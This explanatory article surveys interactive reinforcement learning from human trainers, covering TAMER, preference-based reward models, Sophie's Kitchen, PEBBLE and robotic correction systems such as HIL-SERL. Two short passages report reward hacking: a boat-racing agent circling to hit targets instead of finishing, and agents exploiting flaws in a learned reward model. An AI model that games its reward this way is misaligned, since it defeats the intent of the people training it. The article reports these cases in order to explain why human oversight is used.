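# Human trainers as the bottleneck in interactive reinforcement learning

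## How an agent learns from a live trainer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a human trainer, who watches the agent as it learns and gives it feedback by praising or criticizing it, offering advice, choosing between two attempts, or taking the controls. Cobot, a software agent whose many users jointly supplied its reward, was one of the earliest such systems, according to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021). Since then, people have trained robots, game characters and language models in related ways.

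Engineers bring in a trainer largely because rewards are hard to write down. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that drove a boat in a race. Its designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the track, and it learned to keep hitting targets instead of heading for the finish. A person watching would soon have objected. But people are slow, get tired, make mistakes and change their minds. Bignold and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, call the human in the loop one of the great strengths of these systems and, often, their biggest obstacle.

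### A thermostat that learns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that must learn to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, say 65°F. The agent has two *actions*, heater on and heater off. The *reward* is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A sensible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, but the agent starts without this rule and switches the heater more or less at random.

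Switching on at 65°F earns nothing right away. Suppose that each step of heating adds one degree. The room passes 66°F and 67°F without reward, and the +1s begin at 68°F. To learn that heating was right, the agent has to count rewards that come later, and so it maximises the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. If γ = 0.9 and the room stays comfortable from the third step on, the return from switching the heater on at 65°F is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The return from leaving it off for good is 0. If γ = 0, both returns are 0, so the agent has no reason to switch the heater on.

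Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: an estimate of the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. Over many repetitions, the value of a comfortable room spreads back from 68°F to 67°F, then to 66°F and 65°F. The *credit assignment problem* is working out which earlier action deserves credit for a late reward, and it is a large part of why reinforcement learning needs so many trials.

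### Four kinds of feedback

A thermostat doesn't need a human trainer because its reward can be written in one line. Other tasks have rewards that are hard to write, even though a person can judge the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is far from clear what function of a robot's sensors would capture the job, but a person can tell whether the table is clean.

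There are many ways to pass that judgement on. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback in them along nine dimensions. Two of these go a long way towards separating the common kinds: whether the trainer means to judge or to instruct, and whether the feedback concerns one piece of behaviour or sets it against another. With the thermostat again as the pupil:

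- *Evaluative feedback* judges what the agent has just done. The trainer presses "good" when the heater comes on at 64°F.
- *Action advice* suggests what to do next: "switch it on now".
- A *preference comparison* is a choice between two pieces of behaviour. The trainer looks at two recorded evenings and picks the steadier one.
- In a *correction* the trainer takes over while the agent is running, reaches for the switch and shows it the right action.

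The borders are soft. Metz and colleagues, for instance, count a recommended alternative action as one form of corrective feedback.

These kinds of feedback require different skills from the trainer. To evaluate or compare behaviour, a trainer only has to recognise when it is good. Advice requires more understanding, and Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a trainer will sometimes know that the agent did badly without knowing why. Taking over the controls can be harder still if the agent is a helicopter or a robot with dozens of joints. But advice and correction give the agent more information. In a state with seven possible actions, "bad" rules out one and leaves six, while advice identifies the one to take. This only helps if the advice is good, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that methods that apply advice directly to the policy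 assume the trainer already knows a near-optimal way to do the task.

It also matters who decides when the trainer gives feedback. Some systems ask for it, while others let the trainer offer it at any time. Metz and colleagues observe that volunteered feedback does not cover a representative sample of the agent's behaviour, because people choose what to comment on. Volunteered approval may well mean more than approval given on request.

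### Adding praise to the reward, or predicting it

Evaluative feedback is the simplest kind to give, and there are two basic ways to use it.

An agent can learn from a live trainer by turning each press of the trainer's button into a number and adding it to the environment's reward, so that R′ = R + F, where F is the trainer's contribution. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe this as arguably the most common version of *reward shaping*. The method is attractive because Q-learning, or nearly any other algorithm, can run unchanged. Some systems drop R and leave the trainer as the only source of reward. Either way, the agent treats praise as reward and maximises the discounted sum of future reward.

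Knox and Stone think a trainer's feedback already accounts for an action's future consequences, so the agent doesn't need to sum it over time. When the thermostat turns on the heater at 65°F, its own reward is still 0, because reward measures only the present moment. A trainer who understands heating says "good" immediately because they have already considered what the heater will do. This also removes most of the credit assignment problem. The agent is left with an ordinary supervised learning task, which is to predict the trainer's signal from a state and an action.

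Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), does exactly this. Call the trainer's real pattern of approval H(s, a) and the agent's learned model of it Ĥ(s, a). At every time step the agent goes through this loop:

1. Read the trainer's signal h since the last step.
2. If h is zero, go straight to step 4. Otherwise compute the prediction error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the state and action just past.
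3. Update the model in proportion to the error, so that its next prediction for that action lies closer to h.
4. Observe the new state, predict the trainer's approval of every available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.
5. Wait for the next time step and start again.

Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for heating at 65°F and the trainer sends +1. The error is 0.8, so in the simplest linear model, with a step size of 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.28. The prediction may never reach 1, but it doesn't have to, because the agent acts just as it would on the trainer's true H as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order.

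The loop skips the update when h is zero because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped training because the result was satisfactory. In step 4, the agent does not deliberately experiment. Knox and Stone found this unnecessary, since a good trainer criticises an unwanted action until its predicted approval drops below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. They concede that this fails when the trainer does not know of an action or cannot judge its worth.

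Nine trainers, after two practice runs each, used TAMER to train agents that cleared an average of about 66 lines per game of Tetris by the third game. In faster tasks, Knox and Stone spread each signal over several recent steps, because nobody can label an action within a fraction of a second. A TAMER agent learns only from its trainer, and Knox and Stone expect the information the trainer provides to limit its performance. If an agent adds praise to an environmental reward, that reward can still counteract the trainer's mistakes.

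### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison contains no number to add or predict. It says that clip A is better than clip B, without saying by how much. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that Christiano and colleagues applied to short clips of an agent's behaviour. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that a learned function predicts for the steps of clip A. Then

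P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [ exp R(A) + exp R(B) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp( −(R(A) − R(B)) ) ]

Each clip's chance depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the sums are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50% chance. A clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three has a 95% chance. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

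Fitting the function means choosing the parameters that make the trainer's actual choices most probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the trainer picked. If the model gives one clip a 73% chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31 when the trainer picks it and 1.31 when the trainer picks the other, so a surprising answer changes the parameters more. When the trainer calls the clips equal, each gets half the weight in the loss. Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that the trainer cannot compare.

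Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts and updates its policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips and shows them to the trainer. The third refits the reward model to all the trainer's answers so far. The reward model replaces the environment's reward, so the agent, unlike a TAMER agent, looks beyond the next step and has to solve the credit assignment problem like any other reinforcement learner.

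The formula assumes that the trainer is indifferent to the order of events within a clip and almost never errs when one clip is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues rejected the second assumption and instead assumed a 10% chance that the trainer answers at random, which turns the predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05 and keeps it from exceeding 95%. Without this adjustment, one careless click on an obvious pair would have a very large effect on the fit.

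*PrefMoE* (2026), a proposal for more robust reward models, still starts from this formula, with labels of 0, 1 and 0.5 for the two choices and a tie. Developers of language models also use it to compare two answers to one prompt, fitting the reward model so that the preferred answer scores higher. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the setting is otherwise simpler than a robot's. The whole answer counts as a single action with a single score, it usually does not determine the next prompt, and implementations usually set γ to 1.

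### Sophie's Kitchen

Most of this mathematics assumes that a trainer behaves like a function, giving roughly the same signal each time the agent takes the same action in the same state, and that the signal is about that state and action. Three years before TAMER, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, examined how people actually behave when they control the reward.

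Sophie's Kitchen is a video game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The world has around 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give a reward of −1 and end the attempt. Sophie learns by plain Q-learning with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. The trainer can use the mouse to send a reward from −1 to +1 at any time, and Sophie keeps acting without waiting for it. The trainer can also click on an object to show that a reward is about that object. The program logs these clicks, but the learning algorithm treats such rewards like any others.

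Eighteen people played, for $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could finish alone. The experimenters told them that they could not tell Sophie what to do, only send feedback. All but one succeeded in teaching the task. (A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some of the analyses cover only the 13 people who completed everything.)

The players rewarded actions that Sophie had not yet taken. For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had just used, as ordinary feedback would. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 players praised an empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf and Sophie faced it. Nothing about that situation merits praise, so the message can only mean "take this one next". Q-learning cannot interpret the message that way, because it credits the reward to the last action. Suppose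 Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the trainer, wanting the bowl next, clicks on it and sends +0.8. If the estimates all start at zero, the algorithm raises the value of putting down the spoon by 0.24 and learns nothing about the bowl.

It is less clear how far this generalises. Making objects clickable tends to encourage pointing, and the measure captures only messages about objects, so nobody knows how many of the ordinary rewards were also meant to guide future actions. Still, the players did this even though their instructions described the messages as feedback, and several said in interviews that they had been trying to steer the agent.

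They also praised much more than they criticised, with 69.8% of rewards positive on average. Most players already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement cannot fully explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations, which the experiment cannot separate. People may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child or a pet, and some said they thought she would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on criticism because a Q-learning agent does not visibly react to it.

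The last finding was that players gave more feedback as training went on, although the researchers had expected it to taper off as the novelty faded. The ratio of rewards to actions averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of training, and for many players it approached or passed 1. Sophie registered only the latest reward in each cycle, so some rewards were presumably lost when the ratio exceeded 1. Thomaz and colleagues attributed the rise to a change in how players understood the learner. Q-learning looks random for a long time and then improves in jumps, usually after a restart, and players reported that at some point they realised their feedback was working and so gave more of it. This timing does not suit the algorithm, which benefits most from early rewards. A similar change in understanding made object clicks less common, because many players tried them, noticed that they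 made no difference, and stopped.

The interviews only weakly support that explanation, and the study was small, with eighteen people and one cake-baking task. The players also rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. If anything, that makes the results more striking, since they had some chance of guessing what the algorithm needed. The team then planned versions with a separate channel for guidance, an "undo" response to criticism, and a gaze that showed when Sophie was undecided. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* project page, agents designed around these human habits learned faster and more effectively.

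### Seven ways in which trainers vary

Later researchers have tried to list such departures systematically. Bignold and colleagues name seven traits in which information from humans varies. Their list has no separate entry for rewarding an action in advance, and an algorithm that assumes all feedback is about the past would treat such a reward as inaccurate.

- *Accuracy*: how well the information fits the current situation; confusion, poor knowledge, noise or malice can all lower it.
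- *Availability*: whether the trainer is there at all, and responds within the time allowed.
- *Concept drift*: a shift in aims or understanding over time, so that trainer and agent end up working towards different goals.
- *Reward bias*: a teaching style that leans towards praise or towards criticism.
- *Cognitive bias*: preconceptions about the agent and the task, which lead trainers to advise on the parts they know and neglect the rest.
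- *Knowledge level*: how much the trainer knows, whether a little about everything or a lot about one aspect; it can change as the trainer watches.
- *Latency*: how long the information takes to arrive; if the delay is too long, the agent may apply it to the wrong state.

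## How many judgements an agent needs and what they cost

Even a trainer with none of these faults can make only a limited number of judgements an hour. An agent that learns by trial and error may take a million steps before it performs well. If a person spends two seconds rating each step, the job takes about 556 hours, or nearly fourteen weeks of full-time work. Comparing 1,000 pairs of short clips, at five seconds a pair, takes about 1.4 hours. Researchers have spent much of the past two decades trying to cut the trainer's time this much without producing a worse agent.

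### Why the demand is so large

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the experience an agent needs grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task, until training on a real machine becomes impractical. Sophie's kitchen, a small world by current standards, has about 10,000 states. If we assume for simplicity that each state offers four actions, a complete policy must choose one of the four in each of the 10,000 states.

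A single judgement fills in very little of that list. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. A yes or no carries at most one bit. Naming the right action out of n equally likely ones carries log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four actions and about 2.8 for seven. The complete kitchen policy therefore takes 20,000 bits, which a trainer could supply with 10,000 pieces of advice or at least 20,000 yes-or-no answers. At two seconds each, 20,000 answers would take about eleven hours.

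A judgement of "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit. If a trainer says "good" nine times out of ten, the average answer carries only 0.47 bits, because the agent could usually have guessed it. A comparison of two clips also carries at most one bit, or 1.6 bits if the trainer can call a tie.

Sophie needs to learn the right action only for the states along one route to a finished cake, so a trainer doesn't have to teach her the whole list. An agent that generalises can also apply one judgement to many similar states. Most of the reductions in trainers' work described below depend on one of these two facts.

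Agents need even more judgements when each attempt involves many steps. If the trainer only says "bad" at the end of a 300-step attempt, the agent gets a single bit of information about 300 decisions and needs many more attempts to work out which of them caused the failure. The trainer can avoid this by judging individual steps, but then has to watch all the time.

The trainer also cannot do all the judging in advance. The first judgements of an untrained robot arm cover only its flailing, and once the arm can reach the cup, it gets into situations nobody has judged. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, count it as a strength of live teaching that the feedback covers the situations the learner actually meets, while recorded demonstrations cover the ones an expert meets. But the trainer has to keep coming back to give that feedback.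 Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved the agent's performance and stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

### A fast start in Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested how far people get by judging single actions. In Tetris, the agents of their nine trainers did far better at first than programs that learned without a trainer, and far worse in the end:

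| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The genetic algorithm showed no learning until game 500, but it eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents. More hours of the same feedback would probably not have brought the TAMER agents to that level. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent's play any further.

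The contrast was milder in Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to gain enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained TAMER agents for it, and Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that learned from the environment's own reward. One version was tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout and the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which they were about level with it. Agents from the five best trainers beat both versions throughout, while those from the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Whether a trainer had a computer science background made little difference.

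If anything, these results understate the head start, because the episode counts exclude the tuning of Sarsa. Knox and Stone tuned each version with fifty or more rounds of search, testing new settings in each round.

In both games, agents trained with human feedback improved quickly at first but did not reach a high level of play. The Tetris comparison cannot show that the trainers alone limited performance, because the record-breaking programs also used different learning algorithms, and a TAMER agent can only learn behaviour that its simple model can represent. But an agent whose only goal is a person's approval has no reason to go beyond what that person can recognise as good. Knox and Stone suggested relying on the trainer early in learning and on the environment's reward, where there is one, for fine-tuning. Robotics researchers later built systems that work in a similar way.

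### Letting a reward model do most of the judging

A million judgements are practical if a program makes nearly all of them. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used a reward model to do this for simulated robots and Atari games.

The trainers were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, at three to five seconds a pair. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough, or 35 to 58 minutes of work at that pace. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach behaviours that are hard to write a reward for, such as a backflip.

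Seven hundred answers contain only about 700 bits, so the method has to rely on generalisation. A neural network that has learned what makes one clip better than another can score millions of steps that no one has seen. On some tasks, agents trained on human comparisons outperformed agents trained on the task's own reward, probably because people gave credit for progress that this reward did not measure.

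Using short clips also made each comparison faster. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, so they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Comparing single frames would have been barely any faster, and the answers were much less useful.

A reward model reduces the time a trainer spends giving judgements, but not the time the agent spends practising. An Atari agent still needs thousands of hours of play to become good. A simulator can run those games faster than real time, but a physical robot has to practise in real time while someone supervises it.

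### Getting more from each answer

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, went after two kinds of waste in this procedure.

At the start of training, an agent acts at random, so the trainer has to choose between two clips of meaningless twitching. PEBBLE has the agent explore by itself before anyone gives feedback. The agent is rewarded for novelty, measured as the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has already visited. The reward is larger in less crowded regions, so the agent spreads out and learns coherent movements that the trainer can then compare.

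The second kind of waste is discarding old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, since the reward model keeps changing and old rewards go out of date. Suppose the thermostat agent stored "heater on at 65°F, predicted reward 0.1" in its memory, and after twenty more comparisons the model would predict 0.7 for the same step. Learning from the stored 0.1 would pull the agent the wrong way. PEBBLE keeps the experience and recalculates the reward of every step in memory after each update to the reward model. The agent can then learn again from all its stored experience, using current rewards. It therefore needs less new experience to act on the trainer's answers, which shortens the time a person has to spend supervising, although the answers themselves carry no more information than before.

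PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used as few as 48 pieces of human feedback for swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and 40 for a pendulum. Results from so little feedback are imprecise. On the pendulum task, agents trained by people without a computer science background reached a mean final score of 328, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 408.

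The program can also reduce the number of answers it needs by choosing which questions to ask. The simplest option is to pick pairs of clips at random. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Lee and colleagues added a third option of asking about pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. This seems to make each answer more informative, because an even pair yields a full bit on average, while a pair in which the model correctly gives one clip a 95% chance of winning yields only 0.29 bits.

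Two clips can be hard to choose between simply because they are equally good, and then the person's answer is close to noise. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by how much models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks. Ideally, the program would choose the question whose answer would most improve the agent, but calculating that would mean averaging over everything the agent might go on to do.

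Counting pieces of feedback can mislead when they are of different kinds. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), a scripted trainer gave one score to each 300-step episode, and the agents eventually matched agents trained on the true reward. The comparison method, PEBBLE, received more than three times as many pieces of feedback. But each PEBBLE question shows two 50-step clips, so three questions take as much watching as one episode. For a human trainer, the difference in effort would have been much smaller than the difference in the count.

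### Asking only when progress stalls

All of these methods still ask on a schedule, whether or not the agent is in difficulty. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent should ask only when it stops improving. Their rule, SPARQ, tracks a measure of progress such as the average return or the distance to the goal. The agent asks for help if

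- progress has fallen by more than a set threshold, or there has been no improvement for a set number of steps;
- it has questions left in its budget; and
- enough steps have passed since its last question.

Each question also counts against the agent, which learns from the adjusted reward

r′ = r + λf − cq

where r is the environment's reward, f is the trainer's feedback and λ is its weight. The variable q is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and c is the cost of a question.

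The agents controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. Without help, the agent finished training with a 61% success rate. An agent that asked at every step reached 100% and used 26.6% of its question budget. SPARQ also reached 100% but used 13.2%, so about half of the other agent's questions were unnecessary.

However, an agent that asked at random moments did just as well, with 100% success on 12.6% of the budget. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the agent sees only the cube's two coordinates. A more basic reason may be that the attempts were so short. The agent that asked at every step averaged 1.33 questions per successful attempt, so a typical attempt must have lasted only a step or two, and the choice of when to ask could make little difference. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, but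 they tested it on one simulated task without human participants. The results support asking less often, but are much weaker evidence for asking at particular moments.

An agent that can ask for advice also frees the trainer to do other things between questions, a benefit that a count of questions does not capture. A trainer who has to decide when to step in must watch continuously. Storing advice and reusing it in similar states would reduce the interruptions further.

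### Taking control in Sophie's Kitchen

The trainer can also send a richer signal. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen and had 40 people teach the cake task in two ways.

In the reward version, participants rated Sophie's last action with a slider. This version also included three additions that Thomaz and Breazeal had already built and found to improve performance: clicking on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, an undo response, and an uncertain gaze. In the control version, participants didn't have to rate anything. Sophie looked at the object or place she was about to use and waited two seconds. If the participant did nothing, she went ahead, and the program gave the action a reward of 0.25. If the participant clicked on something else, she used that instead, and the program gave the new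 action a reward of 0.5.

Each of the 40 participants had three sessions with reward and three with control, and half started with each. Only 5 participants taught the task successfully with reward. With control, 79 of the 120 sessions succeeded. In their first session, people who began with reward spent a median of 16.3 minutes teaching, compared with 9.0 minutes for those who began with control. By the third session, the medians were 6.2 minutes with reward and 2.5 with control. Participants also rated control as less work, and 38 of them preferred it.

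One of the researchers, following an optimal strategy, succeeded every time with both versions, averaging 4.5 minutes with reward and 0.6 minutes with control. This comparison is probably the best measure of how much the richer signal helps, because confusion about the interface doesn't affect the times of a trainer who makes no mistakes. It also shows that few of the kitchen's 10,000 states matter if someone leads Sophie straight along a good route.

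The low success rate with reward is strange, given that only one of 13 participants failed in Thomaz and Breazeal's study. Senft and colleagues point out that their participants knew much less about machine learning, and that many did not reward correct actions consistently. The rebuilt program may also have contributed, because its learning algorithm did not pass value back from later states to earlier ones, so participants had to reward every step. That probably hurt the reward version more, since the control version automatically rewarded every action that a participant allowed.

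Control is also more demanding for the trainer, who has to know the right next action and stay alert. If an inattentive trainer lets a wrong action through, the program rewards it, and someone later has to correct what the agent learned.

### Robots that learn from corrections

Corrections carry even more information on a physical robot. A person who steers an arm sets its motion in six dimensions at once, three for position and three for rotation. Even if each dimension had only eight settings, one steering command could carry 18 bits, and a correction contains a whole series of commands. (Successive commands resemble each other, so the true figure is lower.)

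HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become a standard point of comparison for this approach. Training goes as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier learns from these to recognise when the task is complete, and supplies a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
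3. The robot practises while the operator watches. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, then hands back control.
4. The program updates the policy throughout, drawing equally on a store of human demonstrations and corrections and on a store of everything that happened during practice.

With this procedure, robots learned to insert memory cards into a motherboard, assemble parts of an IKEA shelf and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6. Robots that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, although on most tasks they had as many corrections to learn from. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4.

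Luo and colleagues then replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations on three tasks. Success fell from 100% to 48% for inserting a memory card and to 0% for fitting a car dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The need for corrections therefore depended on the task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robots failed at all three.

These robots learned quickly at first and also reached a high final level of performance, a combination TAMER's trainers could not provide. Human corrections quickly brought the robots to places where success was possible. The classifier's reward then determined which behaviour they kept, so they could replace a person's clumsy movements with faster ones. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the program then overestimates how well things will go and training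 becomes unstable.

HIL-SERL has done less well in tests by other researchers. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared it with a new method, PACT, on five real tasks. HIL-SERL succeeded in 58.0% of trials on average, and in only 10% on the hardest task, assembly. PACT averaged 82.5%. The tasks differ from those of Luo and colleagues, and researchers who propose a new method have less reason to get the best out of the old one, so neither set of results is enough to judge how good HIL-SERL is. But not every laboratory can count on a success rate of 100% after two hours.

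With PACT, the operator was also in control for 32.3% of the time instead of 47.1%, and training took 63 minutes instead of 81. Multiplying the two figures for each task gives roughly 24 minutes of steering per task, down from 40. If the operator has to watch the whole session, however, working time falls only from 81 minutes to 63.

Several other teams reported similar savings. *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human interventions by 57% relative to HIL-SERL and raised average success by 8.6%. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) reported 28.0% less human effort than strong baselines across six tasks. With *Res-HIL* (2026), a robot passed 90% success on an easy peg-in-hole task within a few minutes, with less human control than HIL-SERL. A harder version of the task needed the operator's help for longer.

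Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, works with much larger models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained one to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success, and the program uses its predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The robot's model trains on all the data with these marks attached, then acts with the mark set to "positive". Operators correct some attempts, and the program marks every correction as positive.

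For box assembly, each round of training used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. After two rounds the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour, and it folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. If every corrected attempt lasted the full ten minutes, one round would take 60 hours of an operator's attention. Other jobs needed no corrections. To stop a robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down, the team ran two rounds of 600 uncorrected attempts, and success reached 97%.

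Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over interrupts the robot, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do not improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and leave the finer points to practice. People still have to label the outcomes and reset the scene between attempts.

Physical Intelligence's next method, described in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), made corrections optional. A small network learns to adjust the large model's movements during the most delicate part of a task. A robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable in two hours, and half of its final attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data. Only 15 minutes of the two hours were spent on practice, and resets and other overhead took up the rest. In a case like this, even instant, perfect corrections from a trainer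 would hardly shorten the session.

Corrections can also be unreliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. According to a reference measure of action quality, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. This is a problem for any method that treats every correction as right, and wrong corrections increase the number an agent needs. People may do better with robots they use every day, and a correction can succeed as a whole even if some of its movements are poor.

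### The price of a trainer's time

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per comparison. The cost was so low because anyone could do the work and each answer took a few seconds.

A skilled judgement costs the expert's hourly pay multiplied by the time the judgement takes, and the time can vary far more than the pay. The table applies an illustrative rate of $50 an hour to the workloads in this section and to one more, in which an expert spends ten minutes checking each of 5,000 pieces of work, such as long technical answers from a language model.

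| Work | Hours | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average PACT training session | 1.05 | $53 |
| 1,000 comparisons at 5 seconds each | 1.4 | $69 |
| HIL-SERL training on the timing belt | 6 | $300 |
| 360 corrected box attempts at 10 minutes each | 60 | $3,000 |
| Rating a million steps at 2 seconds each | 556 | $27,800 |
| 5,000 expert reviews at 10 minutes each | 833 | $41,700 |

The last job requires as many judgements as the 2017 comparisons, which would have cost $36 at the minimum wage and only $250 at $50 an hour. The other $41,450 of the last job's cost comes from spending ten minutes on each answer, which helps explain why developers have turned to AI-generated feedback. Better methods of choosing questions can reduce the number of reviews, but they do not make a long answer quicker to check.

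## Late feedback and the action it was meant for

Even a quick, correct judgement can arrive too late and teach an agent the wrong thing. In Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiment, the car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond to what they see in less than 200 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer presses "bad", the car has already chosen another action. If the program applies the signal to the latest action, it may penalise a good action because the one before it was wrong.

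The problem depends on how fast the agent acts. Agents playing Tetris took less than one action per second, and trainers could easily judge each one. In Knox and Stone's experience, trainers can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several per second. An agent can be slowed down in a simulator, though this may change the task, but a real helicopter can't be flown in slow motion.

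### Sharing a signal among recent actions

In fast tasks, TAMER divides each signal among several recent actions, according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one. The designer first chooses a probability density f(x), which describes how likely a signal is to come x seconds after the action it is about. When a signal h arrives, the program does the following:

1. It looks back over the recent time steps and gives each one a share of the credit. For a step that began a seconds ago and ended b seconds ago, the credit c is the area under the density between those two times:

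   c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = b to x = a

The algorithm divides credit for the trainer's signal h among the steps, and the credits add up to 1. Each step has features φ, a list of numbers that describes the state and action. The algorithm multiplies each step's features by its credit c and adds up the results to get the blend φ̄ = c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …. It then predicts the trainer's signal from this blend, using the model's current weights w, and computes the error h − w·φ̄. Finally, it updates the weights in proportion to the error and the blended features, using w ← w + α (h − w·φ̄) φ̄, where α is the learning rate.

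For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 2.5 per second inside that range and zero outside it. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps get these credits:

| Step | Time before the signal | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
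| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

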